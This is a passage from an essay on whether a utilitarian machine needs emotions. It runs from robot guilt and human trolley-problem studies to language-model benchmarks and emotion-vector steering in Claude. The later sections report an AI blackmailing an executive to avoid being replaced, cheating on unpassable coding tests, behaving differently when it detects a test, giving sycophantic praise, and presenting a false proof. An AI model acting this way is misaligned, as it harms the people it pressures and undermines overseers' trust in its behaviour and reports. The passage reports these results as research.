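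Arkin and colleagues' robot would not be act-utilitarian even without the guilt, because it is forbidden to break the laws of war, however much good that would do. It compares consequences only among the attacks that the laws allow. Arkin and colleagues admit that the robot has no model of compassion, but argue that it shows compassion by obeying laws that protect civilians and the wounded. Its obedience does have compassionate effects, but any robot that followed the same rules would be equally compassionate. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to extend the work to compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse in robots that care for children or old people.

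### Emotions that choose between theories

His group later planned to use moral emotions to decide which ethical theory a robot should follow. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, propose a robot that gets recommendations from utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Ross's list of duties. An extended abstract about the project, *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next*, explains that emotions would guide the choice when the theories disagree. These may be the robot's simulated emotions or those of the people it is dealing with. The robot would use its formula for guilt to calculate its level of empathy.

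The researchers chose two situations in which a kind lie might be tempting. In one, the robot plays a game with a child and could lose on purpose. In the other, it teaches an older person to sort pills and could use deception to reduce frustration, at some risk to safety. They planned to ask 100 to 200 members of the public what the robot should do, and to ask ethics experts what each theory recommends. The robot would store the answers as cases and look for similar ones when it faced a new situation. Its choices would count as successful if they matched the choices of typical people or the consensus of experts. As with Moral Coppélia, this tests agreement, so a choice can pass without doing the most good.

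It isn't clear that a utilitarian robot needs other theories in order to respond to people's emotions. Suppose a woman puts one tablet in the wrong compartment, and the robot can either tell her or praise her and quietly move it. The lie would do her 4 units of harm, because she would be more likely to repeat the mistake when she is alone. On a bad day, the correction would cause her 6 units of frustration, so lying is better by 2. On a good day, it would cause her only 3, so telling her is better by 1. The robot uses the same formula on both days and acts differently because her expected frustration has changed.

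Switching theories changes what the robot does only when the other theory recommends a different act. Suppose the robot estimates that correcting her would cause 5 units of frustration and that lying would do 4 units of harm, but its emotional state makes it follow Kant, who ruled out lying. It tells her the truth, although it estimates that the lie would be better. Whenever the robot follows another theory instead of utilitarianism, it accepts a lower estimated total, or at best an equal one. Switching can do more good overall only if the robot's emotions tend to trigger it when the estimate is wrong. For instance, if she looks suspicious when the robot starts to praise her, she may have already noticed the mistake, in which case the lie would do more than 4 units of harm.

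## Studies of people: utilitarian judgement when feeling is weak

Moral Coppélia suggests that emotion could explain why people won't push the stranger off the footbridge. Psychologists have tested this idea by scanning people's brains while they think about such cases and by questioning people who feel less than most because of brain damage or temperament. If moral feeling only obstructs the utilitarian calculation, people with weak feelings should make good utilitarians.

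### Brain scans and reaction times

Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, ran two experiments, each with nine undergraduates, who answered 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner. Some dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to particular people, other than by merely redirecting an existing threat. Pushing the stranger and stealing one person's organs to save five are both personal. Turning the trolley is impersonal because it redirects a threat, and so is keeping the money in a lost wallet, because it injures nobody.

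Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other dilemmas in three regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion: the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus. They produced less activity in regions linked to working memory. The second experiment replicated most of these results and measured how long people took to answer. Greene and colleagues expected people who approved of a personal harm to take longer than people who disapproved, because they would have to overcome their feelings. They did, while approving and disapproving took about the same time in the other dilemmas.

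People may be slow to give any unusual answer. To rule this out, the researchers included personal dilemmas in which most people approve of the harm. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers in a cellar, and someone must smother a crying baby or the soldiers will find and kill them all. Approving of the harm in these dilemmas still took longer than disapproving of it in cases like the footbridge, where disapproval is the usual answer.

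McGuire and colleagues (2009) later reanalysed the response times dilemma by dilemma in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*. The difference came mainly from a few cases in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the harm, so the times are weak evidence that people were overcoming an emotion. The scans are also hard to interpret, because a region active during emotion may be active for other reasons. Nor can a scan rule out John Mikhail's suggestion that people feel bad about pushing because they have already judged it wrong.

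### Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex

Brain damage is better evidence about causes, because the patient's emotions change before the researchers ask for a judgement. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This region, low in the front of the brain, is necessary for normal emotions, especially social ones. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of emotionally repugnant acts that would save more lives. Their answers to other kinds of moral dilemma were normal.

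Six patients is a small sample, but later studies found the same tendency in more people with this damage, and in people with frontal brain injuries or a form of dementia that destroys the frontal lobes. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists these studies and cites one in which patients with ventromedial damage showed a smaller rise in skin conductance, which increases when people sweat with emotion, when they faced personal dilemmas. Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012), in *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, found more utilitarian answers in 20 people dependent on alcohol than in 20 similar people who were not.

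The pattern doesn't appear in every study. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* mentions earlier studies of brain-injured adolescents who were no more utilitarian than others but gave less mature reasons for their answers.

Damage to the hippocampus, which people use to remember and imagine scenes, can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016), patients with this damage were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person, and their skin conductance indicated stronger emotion. Across these studies, approval was lower where emotion was stronger, as Greene and colleagues would expect.

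However, patients with weak social emotions don't always reason like utilitarians. Kahane, Everett and colleagues cite research in which such patients played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets any if the other refuses. If a patient is offered $2 out of $10, refusing costs the two players $10 between them, so a utilitarian will usually accept unless refusing would do some further good. The patients refused unfair offers more often than other people did.

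### Callous people and the footbridge

A person can approve of the push by overcoming a strong feeling or by having only a weak one. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* reviews evidence for both. People with more working memory are more likely to approve, and giving people a second mental task slows their utilitarian answers but not their other answers. This suggests that some people reason their way past their feelings. But people with little empathic concern, which is sympathy for others in trouble, are also more likely to approve, and they may have weaker feelings to overcome. In *Cold or calculating?*, Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013) also linked some utilitarian judgements to reduced activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, which they took as a sign of weaker aversion to harming.

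In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave 208 undergraduates 14 dilemmas like the footbridge, along with personality questionnaires. Students who scored higher on psychopathy, which involves low empathy, coldness and thrill-seeking, were more willing to sacrifice one person. The correlation was 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.35 for Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative attitude to other people, and 0.21 for a sense that life is meaningless. When the researchers considered all the traits together, along with gender and the wish to make a good impression, only psychopathy and Machiavellianism still predicted the answers.

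These correlations leave most of the differences between students unexplained. Earlier studies of criminals and psychiatric patients had failed to find a reliable link between psychopathy and utilitarian judgement. Bartels and Pizarro suggested that those participants may have wanted to seem normal. The correlations undermine the practice of treating approval of the push as a sign of good moral judgement, but they don't count against utilitarianism itself, since a callous person can give a correct answer.

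The details of the 14 dilemmas suggest something else about the callous students. In nine of them, the person answering will die with the rest unless someone is sacrificed. For these nine, the correlations with psychopathy that Bartels and Pizarro printed average 0.27, and for the other five they average 0.15. For Machiavellianism, the averages are 0.27 and 0.09. An impartial person counts her own life as one among several, so her own danger should make no special difference. (The comparison is rough, because three of the five dilemmas without personal danger only involve flipping a switch.)

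Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested the same suspicion directly in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. In four online studies of Americans, they compared people's answers to personal dilemmas with signs that these people cared about the general good.

| Participants | What the researchers compared with approval of the sacrifice | Correlation |
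|---|---|---|
| 194 | Psychopathy | 0.29 |
| 194 | Tolerance of dishonesty at work, such as padding an expense account | 0.25 |
| 283 | Belief that only self-interested acts are rational | 0.16 |
| 283 | Amount of an imagined $100 bonus they would give to charity | −0.12 |
| 190 | Belief in duties to poor foreigners and future generations | 0.01 |
| 232 | Amount of a real $1 bonus they gave to charity | No reliable relation |

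People who approved of the push did not give more to charity or recognise stronger duties to strangers, although we would expect both if their approval came from concern for everyone's welfare. They imagined donating slightly less, but this seems to be due to psychopathy, because the link between approval and smaller donations disappeared once the researchers controlled for that trait.

Kahane and colleagues did not expect some of their results. In the third study, psychopathy was unrelated to people's answers. In the fourth, the amount people actually donated was unrelated to psychopathy or to any of the moral judgements. On average people gave only 36 cents, and 41 per cent gave nothing, so the donations may have varied too little to reveal a relationship.

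The second study also varied whether the sacrifice would save the participant as well as others, or only others. People with more psychopathic traits said they were more likely to carry out the sacrifice if it would save them too, but this made no difference for people with fewer such traits. Partiality is not limited to callous people. *Sidetracked by trolleys* describes research in which people's willingness to sacrifice someone depended on whether compatriots or foreigners would die.

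### Separating harm from concern

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale separately measures two attitudes that an act utilitarian needs. The first, instrumental harm, is a willingness to harm someone when that brings about more good. The second, impartial beneficence, is a concern for everyone's welfare that gives no extra weight to oneself, one's family or one's country.

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018) describes how psychologists and philosophers, some of them from Kahane's group, built the scale. They collected 94 statements and asked 11 moral philosophers, including Peter Singer, how well each statement distinguished utilitarians from others. They then gave 960 people a revised list of 77 statements and used the pattern of answers to choose nine. Five concern impartial beneficence, and one of these says that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure. The other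 four concern instrumental harm, and one of them would allow the torture of an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds.

In a second sample of 282 people, the correlation between attitudes to instrumental harm and impartial beneficence was only 0.14. Of the 97 people who scored above the midpoint on instrumental harm, 47 scored low on impartial beneficence. Another 67 had the opposite combination, so they cared about everyone impartially but would not harm one person to help several.

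The researchers also gave these people "greater good" dilemmas, in which the utilitarian act requires a sacrifice from the agent or the agent's country rather than from a stranger. Impartial beneficence correlated at 0.50 with utilitarian answers to these dilemmas, while instrumental harm had no reliable relation to them. On the footbridge and similar cases, people who scored high on either attitude were more willing to approve of the utilitarian act. The link with impartial beneficence surprised the researchers, because they had found no such link with impartial concern in earlier work.

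People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, while people with more psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm. Sympathy therefore seems to support the utilitarian requirement to help strangers, but to make it harder for people to accept the requirement to harm someone for the greater good.

Among 81 people who study or teach moral philosophy, the correlation between the two attitudes was 0.75. Perhaps people who accept utilitarian arguments learn to combine the attitudes, or people who already have both are drawn to the theory. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations. The combination that act utilitarianism requires is uncommon outside philosophy.

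### Removing an obstacle without supplying a motive

A simple model shows how weak feeling can produce the utilitarian answer on the footbridge and the wrong answer elsewhere. Suppose someone approves of the push if her concern for each person, multiplied by the four extra lives saved, is greater than her aversion to pushing. She gives money to save a stranger's life if her concern is greater than the cost to her, which is 1.5. (All the numbers are invented.)

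| Person | Concern for each stranger | Aversion to pushing | Push the man? | Give the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 10 | 8 − 10 = −2, no | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, yes |
| Beth | 3 | 10 | 12 − 10 = 2, yes | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, yes |
| Colin | 0.5 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1, yes | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, no |

Beth and Colin both approve of killing the man in the footbridge case. Beth approves because she cares more than Anna does about the people on the track, while Colin approves because killing the man bothers him less. His weak feelings give him no reason to help anyone, so he keeps his money when helping would cost him something. A researcher who asked only about the footbridge could not tell Beth and Colin apart.

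Likewise, a machine with no aversion to pushing someone will push if its objective favours it, but that objective need not be everyone's welfare. A machine designed to promote only the welfare of its owner's friends would also push a stranger to save two of those friends on the track. To find out whether a machine counts everyone's welfare, a tester would have to give it chances to help other people in ways that leave the owner's friends somewhat worse off.

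Studies of people who had given a kidney to a stranger, described in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, give further evidence that feeling can supply a motive. The amygdala is a part of the brain involved in responding to threats. The donors had larger right amygdalae than other people, were better at recognising fear in faces and had more empathic concern. People with psychopathy tend to have smaller amygdalae and to be worse at recognising fear. These studies don't prove that sympathy made the donors give, but they fit the idea that noticing distress and caring about it lead people to relieve it.

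Heidi Maibom argues in *Feeling for others* that people don't need empathy or sympathy to be motivated not to harm others. Her main evidence is that some people with frontal lobe damage can't feel either but are still motivated not to do harm. She adds that people feel obliged not to harm themselves, though they probably don't have to sympathise with themselves first. People also have other reasons to avoid violence, such as fear of getting hurt or reluctance to add to a cycle of revenge.

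Maibom also sees a conflict between empathy and moral autonomy, the ability to govern one's own conduct. She thinks that if a man refrains from hitting his brother only because he catches his brother's fear, something other than his own judgement is controlling him. On this view, people aren't autonomous when empathy motivates them, and autonomous people don't need it to motivate them. A follower of Hume would reply that a person's sympathies are part of him, so acting on them is not a loss of control.

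Maibom's evidence counts strongly against the claim that without sympathy nobody could have a motive to spare others. But an act utilitarian needs a motive to help as well as one not to harm. Fear of revenge may stop a man from hitting a stranger, but it won't get him to pay for the stranger's medicine, and it won't protect people who can't retaliate. Maibom's examples show that other motives can do some of what sympathy does, and a machine's welfare objective could perhaps do the rest.

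### How people judge robots that sacrifice one to save many

A utilitarian machine has to take into account what people will think of it, because people who distrust it may refuse its help. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people in total. In the story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. A repairman or a repair robot can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner.

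Participants expected the robot to make the switch more than they did the repairman, and blamed it more than him for doing nothing. Most thought the repairman was permitted to make the switch, but they blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and colleagues found that people blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing, but judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a person.

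This complicates Coeckelbergh's proposal to build robots that appear to have emotions. A humanlike face may comfort a patient, but it may also lead people to hold the robot to human standards, and so blame it for a sacrifice they would have accepted from a less humanlike one.

Blaming a robot for one choice is different from distrusting it, and people may want different things from a robot at a switch and one that gives advice. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. They trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones, and were particularly wary of advisers of either kind who gave utilitarian advice. Even when participants agreed with an artificial adviser's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human adviser.

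Distrust can have larger effects than the act that causes it. Suppose a hospital's machines prevent 200 deaths a year, and one of them can sacrifice a patient to save five others, a net gain of four lives. If news of the sacrifice leads 3 per cent of patients to refuse the machines' help for a year, and those patients are typical, six more people will die, so the sacrifice results in two more deaths overall. But if nobody would refuse help because of the sacrifice, and 3 per cent would refuse it for a year if the machine let the five die, the sacrifice saves ten lives overall, four directly and six by preventing those refusals. The machine therefore needs to predict how people will react. Sympathy helps people predict one another's reactions, though surveys like these could give a machine some of the same information.

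### Why patients are an imperfect model for machines

The patients whom Koenigs and colleagues studied had lost only some of their feelings, unlike a machine that has none. They reacted angrily to unfair offers in the ultimatum game, which suggests that their brain damage can leave a person with little sympathy and a quick temper. A machine without emotions would not refuse an offer of $2 out of spite. Patients and callous students also have selfish desires, which a welfare maximiser lacks.

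The patients also had normal emotions while they were growing up. *Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas et al., 2014) compared people who suffered ventromedial damage as adults with people who suffered it while still developing. Those with early damage were more likely than other people to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit, while those with adult damage rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did. This suggests that children need feeling to learn to care about others' welfare, and that adults can keep much of what they learned after the feeling has weakened.

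A machine has no childhood of this kind, whether or not it has feelings. Its builder can write everyone's welfare into its objective, so it doesn't have to learn to care about others as a child does. But it still has to know what hurts and comforts people, which the patients had learned before their injuries. The care robot, for instance, has to know that an old man who says he doesn't want to be a nuisance may be in pain.

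## Tests of trained models: utilitarian answers, rewards and emotion-like states

The designers of Jeremy and Moral Coppélia wrote the formulas those programs use, so anyone can look up how each one weighs a person's pain. Nobody writes such a formula for a large language model. Developers train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, mostly written by people, and then to behave as a helpful assistant. This produces billions of numbers, none of them labelled as the weight of anyone's welfare. If the model chooses the act with the best total welfare, it does so because of what it learned in training.

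Researchers can ask a trained model for moral verdicts, or reward it for utilitarian choices and see what it learns. They can also look inside it for states that resemble emotions, change them, and see whether the model acts differently.

### Answers to the Oxford scale

In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 language models to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. An act utilitarian should score high on both parts of the scale, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. Because the way a question lists the possible answers affects models' responses, the researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and ran each version ten times.

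Some of the averages were as follows:

| Who answered | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Ten of the 14 models that answered consistently about impartial beneficence endorsed it more than lay people did. Nine of the 11 that answered consistently about instrumental harm rejected it more firmly than lay people did. None of those 11 reached the scale's midpoint of 4 on instrumental harm, so none answered like an act utilitarian. Larger models tended to endorse impartial beneficence less, which brought them closer to lay people. The averages were similar when the researchers tested nine of the models on 90 new statements.

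All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores may not describe current ones. People with more empathic concern tend to answer the same way, which might suggest that the models have something like sympathy, but training could also explain the pattern. Developers train assistants to be helpful to everyone and to avoid endorsing harm, and a model could learn from that alone to disagree with statements about torture and killing. The scale was designed for people, who have not had this training.

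### Wording, inaction and company

An average also doesn't show how much a model's answers vary. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites several studies in which models gave inconsistent verdicts on the same moral dilemma, or changed their verdicts when the wording changed slightly. People's verdicts can change with wording too. But if a model recommends waking the old man on one run and leaving him asleep on the next, neither answer is good evidence that it has a settled view about his welfare.

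One possible source of error is omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting even when the results of doing nothing are as bad or worse. In the painkiller case, waking the old man scored −2.8 and letting him sleep scored −3.6. A robot that subtracted an extra 1 unit for acting would score waking him at −3.8 and let him sleep, although nobody would suffer that extra unit.

*OMIT the Action* (2026) aims to measure this bias independently of framing, and cites earlier work reporting that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. Framing matters because a model that tends to answer "no" can appear biased towards inaction when asked whether to act. Suppose the two options had equal totals, and a model answered "no" to "Should I wake him?" 80 per cent of the time and "no" to "Should I leave him asleep?" 40 per cent of the time. It would choose inaction 80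 per cent of the time with the first question and 60 per cent with the second, an average of 70 per cent. The model is therefore biased towards inaction, but by less than the first question suggests. It also leans towards answering "no", which it does 60 per cent of the time across the two questions.

Verdicts can change when models discuss a case with one another. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Each model rated how acceptable it would be to break a moral norm for the greater good, first alone and then in a group of two or three copies of itself. The copies talked for six rounds, tried to agree and then rated it again privately.

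All six models became more utilitarian in groups, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. The change appeared in personal dilemmas like the footbridge but not in impersonal ones. In personal dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8.

Human groups also become more utilitarian, and one proposed explanation is that being in a group reduces stress and negative emotion. A later study instead found that people in groups pay more attention to consequences. Its questionnaire separately measures how much people's verdicts depend on consequences, moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. Keshmirian and colleagues gave the models this questionnaire and other scales, and found a different pattern. In groups, some models became less sensitive to norms, while others became more impartial between strangers and people they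 knew.

So two groups can move towards the same verdict for different reasons, and only one might do so out of greater concern for the people affected. If a hospital used several copies of a model to check one another's advice, the group could also recommend sacrificing a patient more readily than any copy would alone, so the hospital would have to test the group as well as the single model.

### From verdict to conduct

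Carl said that giving away his second car was right, but he kept it. A language model can fail in the same way, because the training that shapes its answers about ethics may not affect what it does when carrying out a task.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models' conduct with a simulation called MoralSim. The models played repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. In both games, each player can gain by letting the others down. The researchers put the games in a moral setting, where the most profitable choice might mean breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. Even when the moral context was explicit, the models often failed to act on it, particularly when doing so would lower their payoff.

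This is evidence that models don't reliably act on the moral facts they know. It doesn't quite show that they act against their own verdicts, since a model might have judged that breaking the contract was acceptable. To show that, a researcher would have to ask each model what it ought to do and then put it in that situation. If a model said in 90 of 100 trials that it should keep the contract, but kept it in only 55, it would have acted against its own verdict in at least 35 trials.

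Simulated wars also suggest a gap between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) cites research in which three leading models, including Anthropic's Claude, used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises and never chose to withdraw. Most of the models that took the Oxford scale, including an earlier Claude, rejected harming people for the greater good. The comparison is loose, because the models were different versions and a model may treat a war game as only a game, but the questionnaire answers would still have been a poor guide to how the models played.

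### Training on a utilitarian reward

Researchers can reward a model for raising welfare instead of asking it about welfare. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* with Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. After each batch of games, a learning algorithm adjusted the model to make the better-rewarded choices more likely.

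The utilitarian reward in each round was

R = model's points + opponent's points,

with a penalty of −6 if the model answered with anything except one of the two permitted moves. The payoffs give these rewards:

| Model | Opponent | Model's points | Opponent's points | Utilitarian reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 4 |
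| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Whatever the opponent does, a selfish player gets 1 more point in any single round by defecting, while a player given the utilitarian reward gets 2 more by cooperating.

The model's main training opponent was a simple program that copied the model's previous move. The model learned to defect under a selfish reward, which counted only its own points, and to cooperate under the utilitarian reward. A model that spent the first half of its training on the selfish reward also became more cooperative when the researchers switched to the utilitarian one.

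The instructions didn't mention the opponent's welfare. The model had to say which move it would make to get the highest possible score in points, without explaining its reasoning. The reward therefore changed what the model did without changing its stated task. Its answers were only a couple of tokens long, so they didn't show why it cooperated.

Tennant and colleagues then tried the trained model on other games, with new names for the moves. In one game, players sometimes had to defect to get the best total. The utilitarian model kept cooperating almost regardless of the payoffs or its opponent's last move. The researchers measured such failures as moral regret, the best moral reward available minus the moral reward the model got. For example, if defecting would have brought the two players 8 points in total and cooperating brought them 2, the regret would be 6.

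Tennant and colleagues suggest that training on the prisoner's dilemma biased the model towards cooperation. In that game, "choose the best total" and "always cooperate" lead to the same move every time, so the reward could not train the model to follow one rule rather than the other. *MoralReason* (2025) also argues that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had learned a general moral framework. It trains models on their moral reasoning as well as their choices. That would give researchers more to examine, though the reasons a model states can differ from what causes its choices.

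The game also made welfare unusually easy to measure, because the points were in the table. Tennant and colleagues point out that a utilitarian reward requires knowing, or reliably estimating, what everyone affected receives. Someone would have to know or estimate the old man's −10 before rewarding the care robot for sparing him the pain.

### Rewards for empathy and guilt

A builder could write a reward for empathy in almost the same form:

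R = model's points + *e* × opponent's points,

where *e* is how much the model's reward depends on the other player's gains. If *e* is 0, the reward is selfish, and if it is 1, the reward is the utilitarian one. Against an opponent who cooperates, cooperating is better when

3 + 3*e* > 4, which means *e* > 1/3.

Against one who defects, it is better when

4*e* > 1 + *e*, which again means *e* > 1/3.

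So a model that learned its reward perfectly would cooperate in every round whether *e* was 0.4 or 1. To tell these values apart, a tester would need a different choice, such as giving up 3 points so that the other player gains 4. This would raise the model's reward by 1 if *e* was 1, which gives the other player's points full weight, but lower it by 1.4 if *e* was 0.4, in which case the model should refuse.

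Another reward that Tennant and colleagues used was the model's own points, minus 3 whenever it defected against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round. They described this penalty as a rule against betrayal, but in training it does what guilt might do for a person. If the opponent cooperates again, defecting earns the model 4 − 3 = 1, while cooperating earns 3. The model learned to avoid such betrayals, though overall it defected about as often as it cooperated.

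This penalty applies only during training, whereas the guilt in Arkin's military robot limits what the robot does during a mission. Training may or may not have left the finished model with an internal state that functions like guilt, and the same uncertainty applies to empathy. A utilitarian reward shows what the trainers wanted the model to value, and the model's choices show what it does in the tested cases, but neither shows whether the other player's welfare motivates it.

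### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in the internal states of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. A model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers had Claude write 205,200 short stories, each about a character feeling one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then recorded Claude's activations as it processed the stories.

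For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations and subtracted the average for all the emotions to get the emotion's vector. If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for desperate characters and (3, 2) for all characters, the vector for desperation would be (2, 0). The researchers also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. They could then measure how strongly a vector was active in new text, or "steer" the model by adding some of the vector to its activations.

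The vectors responded to meaning as well as to particular words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed with the size of the dose. A vector for anger became active while Claude considered a request to encourage young people with low incomes to spend money on chance-based games. Claude refused the request. In a person, anger at such a request would be indignation, a moral feeling. The researchers did not remove the vector to see whether Claude would then have helped, so this example shows only that the vector was active before the refusal.

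Steering does test for causes. In one experiment, Claude played an assistant at a company that was about to replace it. The company's emails revealed that the executive in charge, Kyle, was having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues counted how often Claude blackmailed him:

| Change to the activations | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
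| Less "calm" | 66% |

The changes were only about 5 per cent of the usual size of the activations. The researchers had to use an earlier version of the model because the final one too often detected that it was being tested, and never blackmailed Kyle. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model can detect the test.

Desperation also made Claude cheat more at programming. The researchers gave it tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Cheating rose from about 5 per cent when they suppressed the "desperate" vector to about 70 per cent when they strengthened it. In one example, the steered model cheated but showed no sign of desperation in what it wrote, so someone reading its reasoning would have missed the cause.

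### What the states move the model to do

These experiments also provide evidence that a model can identify an act as wrong and still do it. Without steering, Claude sometimes expressed concern about the ethics of blackmail but went ahead anyway. When the researchers reduced its calm, it described what it was doing as blackmail and still did it.

Reducing the vector for nervousness made blackmail more common, and Claude's responses then contained few moral reservations. In one case it wrote that "using leverage to achieve good outcomes is strategic excellence". This resembles the result for the callous students, who had less aversion to overcome before approving of a sacrifice. It also shows that a model can give utilitarian-sounding reasons for an act that mainly protects the model.

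Desperation changed the model's behaviour, but not in a way that aimed at the greatest total well-being. An act-utilitarian machine would need a state that responds to other people's suffering and leads it to relieve that suffering. Guilt, remorse and sympathy are among the 171 emotions, but the effects above come from desperation, calm and nervousness.

The closest candidate that Sofroniew and colleagues describe in detail is the vector for "loving". It was active when users described emotional situations, such as a dog's death or an eviction notice. Strengthening it made Claude more sycophantic, so that it agreed with people when it should not have. One user believed that his paintings predicted disasters and was afraid to keep painting. Claude normally suggested ways to test the belief, but with the vector strengthened it praised his "gift" and encouraged him. Suppose the praise would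 raise his welfare by 2 units today but lower it by 10 over the next year by reinforcing his delusion. The net change would be −8, so affection would have led the model to the wrong act.

Turning the vector down made Claude harsher, so it did not solve the problem. Like human sympathy, the state is useful only if something else checks the behavior it leads to.

The emotion vectors also affected which activities Claude said it would prefer. Strengthening the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual scale for such scores, that increase would lead Claude to pick the activity over a previously equal one about 77 per cent of the time. The test measured stated preferences between descriptions of activities, which may differ from what Claude would do.

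### Whether these states are emotions

The desperation vector is at least partly functional affect, since it responds to a situation and changes the model's behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that it does less than a human emotion. Emotions in people and animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's representations alter its output without this reorganisation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise concludes that the best evidence is for concepts of emotion rather than complete artificial emotions.

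The vectors also differ from human emotions in that they mostly track whichever emotion matters to the next few words, whereas a woman who gets terrible news stays sad while she reads a cheerful advertisement. The same vectors respond to the emotions of Claude, a user or a character in a story. If activity in the "desperate" vector proved feeling, Claude would feel desperate every time it wrote about a desperate character. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results don't imply any subjective experience. On the hedonistic theory, then, the vectors neither establish nor rule out that the model has a pain to include in the total.

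Peiris raises a different doubt, that the vectors may track situations instead of emotions. People use words such as "desperate" when someone is running out of options, so a vector for "few options left" would overlap with one for desperation. Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which strengthening vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common and strengthening those for negative emotions made them less common. Strengthening a vector for perfectionism, a character trait, also reduced these actions, as did strengthening one for paranoia. Peiris thinks both may put the model in the kind of situation where people are careful.

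In another episode, Mythos Preview tried to prove a statement that could not be proved. Its desperation vector became more active as it failed and less active when it settled on a trick. The vectors for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented a false proof. Peiris argues that they tracked whether the model had gone from being stuck to having an answer, not whether the answer was good.

A defender of functional emotions can reply that people also feel satisfied with wrong answers, and that a confident person may act rashly where a frightened one stops to check. Peiris objects that the theory becomes hard to test if every pattern can be matched to some emotion. Even if Peiris is right, a state that represents "few options left" and pushes the model towards extreme measures would do part of what desperation does in a person. It would still count as functional affect in a limited sense,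 but the human name would be a poor guide to what it does next.

### Replications in other models

Some of these findings also hold outside Claude. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the first part of the study on Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. As in Claude, the main difference among the vectors was between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. This difference had a correlation of 0.72 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second difference, between calm and excited emotions, appeared less reliably, and Hollowell did not count it as replicated.

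Hollowell used a version of Gemma without assistant training. Much of the pattern was already present in the numbers that represent single words, before the model processed any context. This supports the view that models learn about emotions from human writing. Such knowledge could help a machine estimate how people feel, but a model can have it without caring about them.

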